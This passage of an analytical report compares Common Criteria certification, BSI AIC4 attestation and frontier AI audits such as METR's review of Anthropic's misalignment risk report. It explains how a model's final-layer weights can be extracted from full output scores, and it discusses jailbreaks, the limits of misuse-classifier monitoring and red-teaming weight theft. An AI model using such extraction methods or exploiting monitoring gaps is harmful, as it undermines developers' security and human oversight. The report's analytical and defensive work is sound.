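Public claims to an AIC4 report are much harder to find, although *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the catalogue well known. Alibaba Cloud (2023) listed AIC4 among its German qualifications but did not name the services, the date or the type of report. The company's February 2026 list for its AI platform, *Security compliance qualifications*, includes neither AIC4 nor C5. The MindSpore project reports a German assessment of Huawei's text-reading service, presumably also under AIC4.

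BSI cannot provide a reliable count of AIC4 audits, because auditors do not report the audits or their results to the agency. Some providers may have reports that they show only to customers.

Alibaba Cloud's customers can download its compliance reports only after signing a non-disclosure agreement, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance Practice Overview*. The auditors' opinion on CloudFerro is public, but the published file omits the chapter that lists the controls and the auditors' tests, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the audit was.

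Marketing can add to the confusion. KPMG, which sells these audits, offers help with obtaining "AIC4 certification", although BSI states that there is no procedure for certifying providers against AIC4. KPMG also says that an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, but BSI would in principle accept a comparable cloud catalogue in place of C5.

### What BSI has published since 2025

BSI has decided not to update AIC4, because international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. It hopes the catalogue will contribute to European certification schemes.

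The agency has also published criteria for particular sectors. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* covers one catalogue for public administration and another for finance. The finance catalogue combines questions about procedures with technical tests of areas such as robustness, data quality and IT security. It also links each criterion to the relevant articles of the AI Act, according to iason (2025). A bank could use the catalogue to examine an AI system, but it does not replace AIC4 as a general catalogue for cloud services.

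BSI published a new edition of C5 on 7 April 2026, and it applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The new edition has 168 criteria, up from 121. New criteria cover confidential computing and the separation of customers, and KPMG counts 14 controls for managing encryption keys, up from two. These additions are useful for a cloud company that hosts model weights.

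Rödl & Partner wrote in December 2025 that the draft extended C5's focus to AI. KPMG and Digital Policy Alert do not list AI among the main changes in the final version, so an AI service probably still needs separate criteria for attacks on its model.

The new edition also requires auditors to report in more detail how a provider meets each requirement and deals with deviations. This should make the reports more informative for customers who can get them. It may also add to the cost, and heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes that the expense already favours established companies.

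### Attestation and Common Criteria compared

| | Common Criteria evaluation | AIC4 attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A product, or part of one, in an exact version and configuration | The controls a provider uses to develop and run an AI service |
| Attacker | A stated attack potential | The attacks identified in the provider's risk analysis, with no common score |
| Depth of testing | The laboratory attacks the product, more thoroughly at higher levels | The auditor checks that controls are suitable and in place and, for Type 2, that they worked |
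| Publicity | The security target and a short certification report are public | The provider decides who sees the report |
| Duration | Often two to five years, but only for the evaluated version | A past date or period; BSI advises customers to request new reports regularly, for example every year |

The 2020 edition of C5 defines information security as protecting information that belongs to the cloud provider's customers, so whether an audit covers model weights depends on which company is audited. If the chat company rents servers from a cloud host, it is the host's customer, and the host's C5 audit covers protection of the weights. In an audit of the chat company, the customers are the people and businesses using the chat service, so the weights fall outside the definition because they belong to the company.

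### Testing a claim about weight extraction

If the chat company claims that nobody can extract its model's weights through the public interface, it first has to define extraction. It might exclude training another model to imitate the answers, because that copies the model's behaviour but not its weights. It would still have to decide how to treat partial extraction.

In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. This gives a list of scores, *z*, with one score for each of the *V* tokens that could come next:

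*z* = *Wx*.

Each list of scores is a linear combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. If the interface returns all the scores, an attacker who collects the lists for slightly more than *h* varied prompts can use linear algebra to work out *h* and recover *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates. If *V* is 100,000 and *h* is 10,000, *W* contains a billion weights. Recovering them would refute a claim that nobody can extract any weights, even though they are only 0.05% of a model with two trillion weights.

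For a Common Criteria evaluation, the company could put the interface and servers inside the target of evaluation and write an extended requirement, such as one stating that an attacker with 100 accounts and $10,000 to spend on queries shall not recover more than 0.01% of the weights, even up to a change of coordinates. The laboratory would try the attack on the last layer, and the product would fail if the attack recovered *W*. The laboratory would also look for other attacks and for software flaws that make a server return the contents of its memory. The developer could compare the results with the real weights under the evaluator's supervision, so the laboratory would not need a copy.

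An AIC4 auditor would assess the claim by examining the company's risk management. Weight extraction is an AI-specific attack, so under SR-02 the auditor should expect the company's analysis to cover it, along with safeguards such as limiting messages and hiding scores. A Type 2 audit could establish that the limits applied throughout the audit period. BSI's explanation does not require the auditor to attempt an extraction. If the company had wrongly concluded that showing the scores was harmless, an auditor without machine-learning expertise might well accept that conclusion.

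### Changing services and untested resistance

Attestation suits a service that changes often better than Common Criteria certification does. Microsoft Intune's Common Criteria certificate covers a single release, whereas a control such as "the security team tests every new model for weight extraction before release" applies to all releases. A Type 2 auditor can check whether the team ran those tests.

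Suppose the company released 50 versions in a year and skipped the test for five of them. An auditor who checked the records of ten randomly chosen versions would have a 69% chance of finding at least one skipped test. Checking 25 would raise the chance to about 97%. A laboratory that examined one version thoroughly would learn nothing about the other 49. The auditor can also examine staff vetting and supplier management instead of assuming they are adequate.

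But the company could run the same inadequate test 50 times and still get a favourable opinion. BSI concedes that an audit report does not by itself mean a service is robust enough for a customer's purpose, and leaves that judgement and any remaining risk to the customer. A customer is unlikely to be able to judge resistance to extraction from a list of procedures. The laboratory's attack is much stronger evidence about that resistance than the auditor's opinion, at least until the interface changes.

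An attestation audit could include better evidence without becoming a product evaluation. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends defining the claim, system boundary, types of disturbance, failure modes, assumptions and justified exclusions, which would cover much of what a security target contains. The chat company could state its extraction claim in this form and make an attack by a specialist team one of its controls. The auditor would check that the attack took place before each release and that the company fixed any weaknesses. The report would need to include the team's methods and results, because customers cannot judge how well the model resisted the attack if they know only that it took place.

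## Who evaluates, who pays and what the evaluator may see

A report may not show how hard a testing team tried, even if it includes the team's methods and results. The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Critics have long argued that this arrangement reduces security evaluation to paperwork.

### Why laboratories might compete on ease

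Certification is supposed to show buyers which products are good in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Anderson and Fuloria illustrate the problem it addresses in *Certification and Evaluation* with a town that has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost all the cars on sale are bad.

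Certification helps buyers identify good products only if a certificate costs more to get for a bad product than for a good one. Suppose a certificate brings in $500,000 of extra profit. If a developer with a good product can get one for $300,000, but a developer with a weak product would have to spend $1 million, mostly on repairs, only the good product gets certified. If a lenient laboratory lets the weak product through for $350,000, both products get certified and buyers can't use the certificates to tell them apart.

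Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, see a conflict of interest in Common Criteria because the developer selects and pays the laboratory. A developer will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) repeat this criticism in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts on Common Criteria and an aviation software standard.

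The argument also depends on buyers being unable to tell a strict evaluation from a lenient one. This is plausible, since both lead to the same certificate and the detailed technical report stays confidential. The rules must also leave room for leniency. Ferreira and colleagues cite an instruction to determine that a design is an "accurate and complete" version of the security requirements, which two evaluators could reasonably apply with very different amounts of care.

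If all this is true, strict laboratories should lose business. Murdoch and colleagues report that some laboratories with high standards complain of this, although a laboratory that had lost clients for other reasons might say the same. Anderson and Fuloria cite a clearer result from another field, Ben Edelman's 2006 finding that websites certified under the TRUSTe privacy scheme were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites.

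### The PIN terminal that nobody certified

Shops use PIN terminals to read customers' bank cards. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the protection profile for these terminals required that tampering with one cost an attacker at least $25,000, but researchers found it very easy to do. One model, the Ingenico i3300, had a rear compartment large enough to hide a device for recording PINs.

A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300 terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association, which ran its own scheme, described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated" and kept the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that then oversaw British evaluation laboratories, disclaimed responsibility.

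The case therefore shows what can happen without a scheme's oversight, and is weaker evidence against evaluations that a scheme oversees. AI companies could create the same confusion by hiring a Common Criteria laboratory privately and advertising the result.

### Counting flaws in certified products

Individual failures cannot show how common bad evaluations are. The sec-certs database project has tried to measure this on a larger scale by using software to match entries in the US National Vulnerability Database to certified products. Patel considers this kind of analysis the right way to estimate how common failures are.

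Matching certificates to vulnerability entries is difficult because they may name the same product differently. Vulnerability counts can also mislead. A popular operating system may have more known flaws than an obscure key store, even if its evaluation was better, because it attracts more researchers. A flaw may also lie outside the evaluated part of the product.

The number of certified products that relied on a chip with the ROCA flaw measures how far one error spread, not how often laboratories make errors.

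A better test of the critics' argument would compare laboratories. Researchers could group similar products by laboratory and count the serious flaws each laboratory missed, including only flaws that were inside the evaluated boundary, existed at certification and were within the assumed attacker's ability. If lenient laboratories were winning business, those that missed more flaws should be gaining clients.

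### How well the safeguards work

National bodies accredit laboratories and can revoke their licences, which should deter careless work. But neither Anderson and Fuloria nor Murdoch and colleagues knew of any laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories may have corrected their mistakes in time, or the authorities may have been reluctant to act.

Anderson and Fuloria describe one reason a government may be reluctant to challenge an evaluation. In the late 1990s, France wrote a protection profile for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, and had a British laboratory evaluate it. The British government thought the French proposal was insecure but let it pass, because challenging the evaluation would have undermined confidence in Britain's own laboratories.

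The national scheme's review of each evaluation is a more direct safeguard, because a reviewer can reject poor work without closing the laboratory. Inventing a result is also hard because, according to Patel, reviewers expect evidence for each test, such as network recordings and screenshots, tied to the exact version of the product.

Published profiles with fixed tests limit leniency further, since every laboratory must run the same checks, but they give more power to whoever writes the tests. Anderson and Fuloria note that American standards for high-security locks required resistance to picking but not to "bumping", a quick way of opening a lock with a specially cut key and a soft hammer. In their view, the lock makers had in effect written the standards around the attacks they could handle.

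Fixed tests also leave the search for new weaknesses to the evaluator's judgement, and the record of an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of how hard the evaluator tried. Patel describes a small version of this problem, in which an evaluator tries a wrong password over an encrypted connection and the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. If an AI safeguard refused a thousand recorded requests, they could have come from a determined expert or from someone who barely varied the question. Reviewers would need to see the attacks, and preferably have a different team repeat some of them.

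Government evaluators remove the commercial incentive altogether. Before Common Criteria, staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products under a standard called the Orange Book. But a developer needed a government sponsor, evaluations often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the market. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the end of such an evaluation.

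Anderson and Fuloria instead prefer certification driven by the buyers who bear the cost of a failure. They recommend this for industrial control systems, whose owners have the knowledge and bargaining power to demand good evaluations. ABB, which makes such systems, funded Fuloria's research.

### Britain's move to principles-based assurance

The United Kingdom stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still recognises other countries' certificates. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has since developed principles-based assurance. An evaluator breaks broad security principles down into claims about the product, then judges whether the evidence supports each claim given the risks the product faces.

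The NCSC wants assurance to be based on risk instead of compliance with a list, and to cover more products and faster changes than the older schemes could handle. These aims apply strongly to AI. A principle such as "the service resists attempts to obtain dangerous help" can stay the same while the attacks used to test it change every month.

Principles-based assurance does less than a fixed profile to prevent leniency, because an evaluator who weighs arguments has more discretion than one who follows a script. Its evaluators therefore need closer supervision. One compromise would be to keep fixed tests for login systems and logs, and to use principles for learned safeguards, for which nobody can write a complete list of tests.

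### Few developers and secrets on both sides

Evaluators of frontier AI depend more on each client because there are few developers. An evaluator with five equally valuable AI clients would lose 20% of its income if one left, while a laboratory with 100 equally valuable firewall clients would lose 1%. Few evaluators have the skills to test a frontier model, so a developer cannot choose among evaluators as easily as a firewall maker can, but it can still decline a voluntary evaluation or offer access only on its own terms.

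Buyers are also in a weak position. Insurers and large companies may be able to demand evidence, but many of the people whom a misused model could harm are not customers. Anderson and Fuloria cite a principle from security economics that if one party guards a system and another suffers when it fails, the first will not work hard enough to protect it. This worry is greater for misuse safeguards than for weight security. A developer whose weights are stolen loses a valuable asset, so it has its own reason to want a strict evaluation, even though outsiders would bear much of the later harm.

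The developer wants to hide its training methods and the details of its defences, and the evaluator may need to hide its attacks so that the developer cannot train against them. This secrecy makes it hard for each side to check the other. The developer may be unable to tell whether a failing result is fair, and outsiders may see neither the attacks nor the defences.

EO 14409, a US executive order from June 2026, sets up a classified assessment of AI models' hacking abilities. The government asks participating developers for access to models above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

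The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would make the evaluator independent of the developer, but not of the government, which sponsors the centres. The centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but less able to challenge a decision that the sponsoring agency strongly wanted.

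### Four levels of confidence in an AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit of an AI company can establish. The levels depend largely on what the auditor may see and how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly conclusions about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for frontier AI |
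| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

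A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) applies to the evaluation of a product, whereas the similarly named AAL describes confidence in conclusions that may cover a whole company, including models it uses only internally. An EAL4 certificate for a weight server would therefore not count as an AAL-4 audit of the company that owns it, or even as an AAL-1 audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and work under standard terms that discourage companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and research into other ways to pay for audits. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Common Criteria schemes already have a similar power, so its value depends on whether the new body would use it. Outsiders could judge this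 more easily if the body published how often it rejects audits and disciplines auditors.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from wider auditing. Its authors also include academics, and not every author endorses every claim.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. On this view, making auditors more independent would not give them anything definite to check. The objection is much weaker for weight security, where an evaluator can test a limit on outgoing data or a rule about who may copy a file.

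### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates risks from AI, has reviewed the claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) with different amounts of access. The report divides its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) into eight main claims. Several use terms such as "unlikely" or "low", which an evaluator cannot test the way a laboratory tests a list of encryption options. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that it had not noticed earlier.

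*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, presents METR's conclusions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

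The reviewers read an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The headline conclusion was the same in both versions, but someone who read only the public one would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

This access was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could notice a weak argument or a worrying example, but would have struggled to discover anything Anthropic had left out.

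Anthropic later gave METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic supplied the hardware and office space. This arrangement is safer for the model weights than sending files to an outside laboratory.

The results, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November in two companion METR reports, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

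| | October review of misalignment | November work on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR used | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the assessment |
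| Main conclusion | Risk was probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence, because some of what METR saw was redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But readers had to rely more on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

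METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can at least learn from this how much of the case they cannot check. A second evaluator with the same access could add a further check by reaching its own conclusion before seeing METR's.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's criticisms in October show that it will publish unwelcome findings, but not what would happen if it recommended stopping a valuable project.

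### Government evaluators inside companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Of three major US proposals for regulating frontier AI in 2026, only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Act was still a discussion draft on 4 December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

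Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but would not create binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models.

Embedded government evaluators would be harder for a company to remove and would not need its fees. They could monitor changes to safeguards and access to weights in real time, including for models the company never releases. But the government would have to recruit people with scarce skills, and evaluators who spent years in one company's offices might come to share its assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly between companies would reduce that risk but give more people access to several competitors' secrets.

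The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could give developers a reason to want a stricter evaluation, because a lenient one would not protect them from paying for harm that a stricter one might have prevented. This incentive would be weaker if courts treated a favourable evaluation as proof that the developer had taken enough care.

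## One-time certificates and continuous testing

Even an evaluator with complete independence and unlimited access tests only the version in the laboratory. Common Criteria certifies what Patel calls a "frozen pair", meaning one version of a product in one configuration. The rules of the EU's scheme, EUCC (published on EUR-Lex), require a certificate to state the product version and how long the certificate is valid.

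The vendor soon updates the certified software, and administrators alter its settings, perhaps by enabling an old encryption option for one customer and never switching it off. The certificate does not reflect these changes. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep running software with a known flaw.

Users of Citrix NetScaler, which manages network traffic and remote access, repeatedly had to choose in 2026 between keeping the certified build and updating to fix vulnerabilities. Between 6 May and 23 October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published four notices about vulnerabilities in the certified build. Each advised users to update to a newer build and warned that the newer build had no Common Criteria certificate.

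### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

Vendors do not have to restart certification after every update. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), sets out three ways to keep a certificate current.

| Process | When it applies | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A minor change to the product or its surroundings | The developer, plus a laboratory if development practices changed | The scheme adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing |
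| Re-evaluation | A major change | A laboratory, reusing earlier results that still apply | A new certificate |
| Re-assessment | The product is the same but attacks have improved | The original laboratory, which updates its vulnerability analysis | The scheme may extend or end the certificate |

A developer who wants maintenance first carries out an impact analysis. The developer lists every change since certification, identifies the evidence each one affects, updates that evidence and retests the product. The scheme then decides whether the changes are minor or major. The number of altered lines does not determine which they are, because a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance.

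For a chat service, a new layout for the log viewer would probably be a minor change. An extra sentence in the system prompt is harder to treat as minor because it could affect answers on any subject, and a retrained misuse classifier is harder still. Japan's IPA reserves maintenance for changes that developers can verify on their own responsibility, without a third-party evaluation. The company could rerun all its old attacks on the new classifier, but it would not know whether the retraining had made new attacks possible.

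Maintenance generally lasts for up to two years after certification, although a scheme may lengthen or shorten this period. It provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the certificate was issued. In Japan, maintenance approval does not extend the certificate's validity, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

Under EUCC, a major change to a certified product should lead to re-evaluation, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example. This is reasonable, since a hurried fix may create a new flaw. But a company that closed a jailbreak in a certified AI service might have to wait for a laboratory to re-evaluate the service before the certificate covered the safer version.

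The schemes also treat failed re-assessments differently. Under EUCC, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. Under the international rules, the original certificate stays valid if the holder publishes the re-assessment report, including the lower level of resistance the product reached. If the holder keeps the report private, the scheme archives the certificate. But re-assessment under the international rules starts at the holder's request, and a company whose classifier is visibly failing has little reason to request one.

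### Patch methods, fixed-time evaluation and monitoring

A scheme can also evaluate how a developer makes patches instead of evaluating each patch. ISO/IEC TS 9569 (ISO, 2023) adds assurance requirements for this purpose. They cover the initial product and the manufacturer's life-cycle processes, but include no tests of the final product. This could save a lot of time, though customers would have to trust that a good process keeps producing good patches. EUCC's certification reports must state whether a product has a patch management procedure and give the result of its assessment.

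There is little public evidence on how well the method works. In October 2026, a certifier from Germany's BSI and the head of a German laboratory spoke about their first experience with it. The abstract of their talk, *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (ICCC, 2026), mentions surprises without describing them and raises the question of whether the method is flexible enough for real situations.

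BSI also has a scheme for fixed-time certification, and another talk on the ICCC programme covered its status. Fixing the evaluation time makes the schedule predictable, but evaluators may search less thoroughly. The approach fits a misuse classifier fairly well, because a claim to resist 40 hours of expert attack already includes a time limit.

Canada has added monitoring after certification. ICCC's *Little Brother Is Watching* (2026) presents this as a response to products that were secure a few months ago and no longer are. Monitoring can help users learn about a flaw and where to find the fix, as with the NetScaler notices. A similar service for AI would need a source of reports. Canada's notices identify each flaw by its number in a public vulnerability list, but Yamaguchi found no comparable catalogue for adversarial examples.

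### How many versions pass during one evaluation

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects an evaluation to finish within six months after it lists the product as under evaluation (*Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions*, 2025). The laboratory evaluates the security target before the listing, so the whole process takes longer. Patel estimates months to years.

If a laboratory had started a six-month evaluation of NetScaler on 6 May 2026, using the fixed build from that day's notice, Canada would have directed users to three newer builds by the time the evaluation ended in early November.

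The number of new versions an AI developer releases during an evaluation is the length of the evaluation divided by the time between releases, rounded down. The release intervals below are illustrative. The six-week column is the time the laboratory spent testing Huawei's MindSpore, and the other two columns represent a full evaluation.

| Time between releases | Six weeks | Six months | Two years |
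|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6 | 26 | 104 |
| One month | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Two months | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Six months | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A more useful figure for customers is the share of the time that they are using a version whose evaluation is complete. If a company releases a model every *I* days, and a laboratory starts a *T*-day evaluation of each model on its release date, the share is

(*I* − *T*) ÷ *I*, or zero if *T* is at least *I*.

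With a release every 61 days and a 42-day evaluation, customers have an evaluated version of the latest model 31% of the time. If the laboratory received each model 30 days before release, it would finish 12 days after release, and the share would rise to 80%. If the evaluation took six months, the share would be zero even with the 30 days of early access.

The objection that evaluation cycles are too slow is therefore strong for models and classifiers, but much weaker for weight storage, since a company can load a new model into the same servers. Counting new versions also somewhat overstates how much of an evaluation result is lost, because successive classifiers may have similar strengths. However, nobody knows how much of the old result still applies until someone tests the new version.

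### NIST's proof about finite safeguards

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, wrote the proof, and his article on it appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May (Vassilev, 2026). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), an earlier preprint, gives the full argument. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

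Vassilev first assumes an ideal AI system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. A policy blocks some of the prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by putting a harmless request in front of it. A "checker" accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

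1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. A search program could then go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
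4. This search program is short, because the only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. A program far shorter than a million bits would therefore output *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can never verify it, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

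Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The proof's unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt *x*, not about whether *x* gets past the policy, and the policy blocks *x* by definition.

A policy that blocks every prompt shows the gap. It has one rule, and all five steps apply to it, yet nobody can jailbreak the system. A help desk that answers only 500 approved questions would be a more practical example. Every useful general chatbot may still have a jailbreak, and test results for current models suggest this, but a proof would have to take usefulness into account.

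Real systems limit prompt length, so Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for finite prompts, but it has the same gap. Vassilev is more persuasive in pointing out that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of a million tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000 prompts of the maximum length alone. Any laboratory can therefore test only a tiny sample, and its verdict depends on the evaluator's skill in choosing that sample.

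*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail between an AI agent and a computer that decides which programs may run. For any non-trivial definition of danger, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and no safe ones. A finite blacklist cannot block every dangerous program at all, because there are infinitely many. But a guardrail can stop them all if it also stops some safe programs, a trade-off familiar from biometric readers.

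Both results are mainly a problem for security targets that contain absolute prohibitions. They don't undermine Common Criteria evaluation itself, because a product can pass with residual vulnerabilities.

### Whether the proof favours continuous testing

NIST recommends three continuing activities: red teaming to find new adversarial prompts, updating the safeguards to resist them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly after a successful attack. The goal is to make new exploits too expensive for attackers.

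This advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem. Each update replaces one finite set of safeguards with another. If every finite set has a prompt that defeats it, so does the set that exists after a thousand rounds of red-teaming, and the red team can never find the last such prompt. The theorem would therefore limit continuous testing as much as a one-time evaluation.

Continuous testing helps because each time a developer blocks a known attack, attackers have to find another. How much it helps depends on how hard each side searches. Suppose the developer's testers and outside attackers are equally skilled and search independently at random. If the testers put in four times as many hours, they will find any given flaw first about 80% of the time. Attackers will still be first for the other 20%, which is why NIST's advice on recovery matters. Finding a flaw first also helps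 only if the developer fixes it before attackers find it too.

The effort an attack requires is also roughly what attack potential is supposed to measure. A developer following NIST's advice therefore still needs a way to rate that effort, and an evaluation could provide a rating as of a specific date.

### Continuous testing in practice

AI developers and governments already do several kinds of repeated testing, and each one finds different problems.

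| Practice | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's standing red team | Flaws in versions that outsiders cannot yet use | The testers work for the company whose product they criticise |
| A bounty programme | Unusual methods, because many people try | It covers only the targets that the developer offers |
| Government tests before release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes with classified knowledge | Time is short and the results may stay secret |
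| Monitoring of real use | Attacks that people actually attempt | It misses attacks that the monitor does not recognise |

Even a large programme can have narrow coverage. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made almost 1.7 million attempts, but only on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results provide no information about hacking advice or the security of the weights. Monitoring can also be interrupted, and Anthropic has disclosed an eleven-month gap.

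A bounty programme counts breaks, but someone must still decide how many are too many. If the developer decides after seeing the count, it can find a reason to keep selling the product. A protection profile would set the limit beforehand.

Secrecy makes this worse, because a developer that finds several serious flaws but publishes nothing looks the same from outside as one that finds none. Full publication would be unwise because it would give attackers working methods, but a developer could publish the subjects covered, the hours spent on each, the testers' level of access, the number of serious breaks and how long each took to fix.

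Continuous tests of weight security need different methods, since a successful test could expose the weights. A developer could store a dummy file the same size as the weights alongside them and pay a red team to try to steal it, starting from an ordinary employee's account. It would be useful to measure how much of the file got out and how long the developer took to notice. The developer and the red team should agree on limits beforehand, to avoid a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Cathedral.

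### Combining certificates with repeated tests

Patel suggests two ways to certify software that keeps changing. A scheme could certify a small, stable core and accept that everything around it will change, or it could certify the release process and spot-check some of the builds. Patel thinks each gives up part of what a certificate now means, and that neither yet exists in a form a scheme could use. Another option is a certificate that expires early unless the product passes a new test after certain events.

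| Design | Weight storage | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the stable core | A good fit: the key store, the software that handles decrypted weights and the device that limits outgoing data can stay the same for several models | A poor fit: the core can include the rule that every message passes through the classifier, but not the learned scores |
| Certify the release process and sample builds | Useful for routine updates to server software | A good fit, if a laboratory attacks the sampled versions |
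| Certificate that expires unless retested | A long period, such as two years, ended early by a new attack on the hardware | A short period, such as 90 days, ended early by retraining or a published universal jailbreak |

If a certified weight store's security target treats the weights as user data, the impact analysis for a new model would be fairly easy. CCDB's examples of minor changes include changes to software outside the boundary, if the interface stays the same. The developer could also use the certified store to tell customers what is running. Patel recommends that every certified product have a command that reports whether the product is in its evaluated configuration. A hosted service could offer something similar by publishing a signed list of the hashes of its current components.

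**Sampled builds.** Suppose the chat company updates its classifier 24 times a year and a laboratory has a one-in-six chance of testing each update. If an update introduces a weakness that persists in later versions, the laboratory will on average first test an affected version at the sixth release, about three months later. If its test finds the weakness half the time, the average delay doubles to six months. The company would also need to run its own attack before every release, and it must not know in advance which versions the laboratory will choose.

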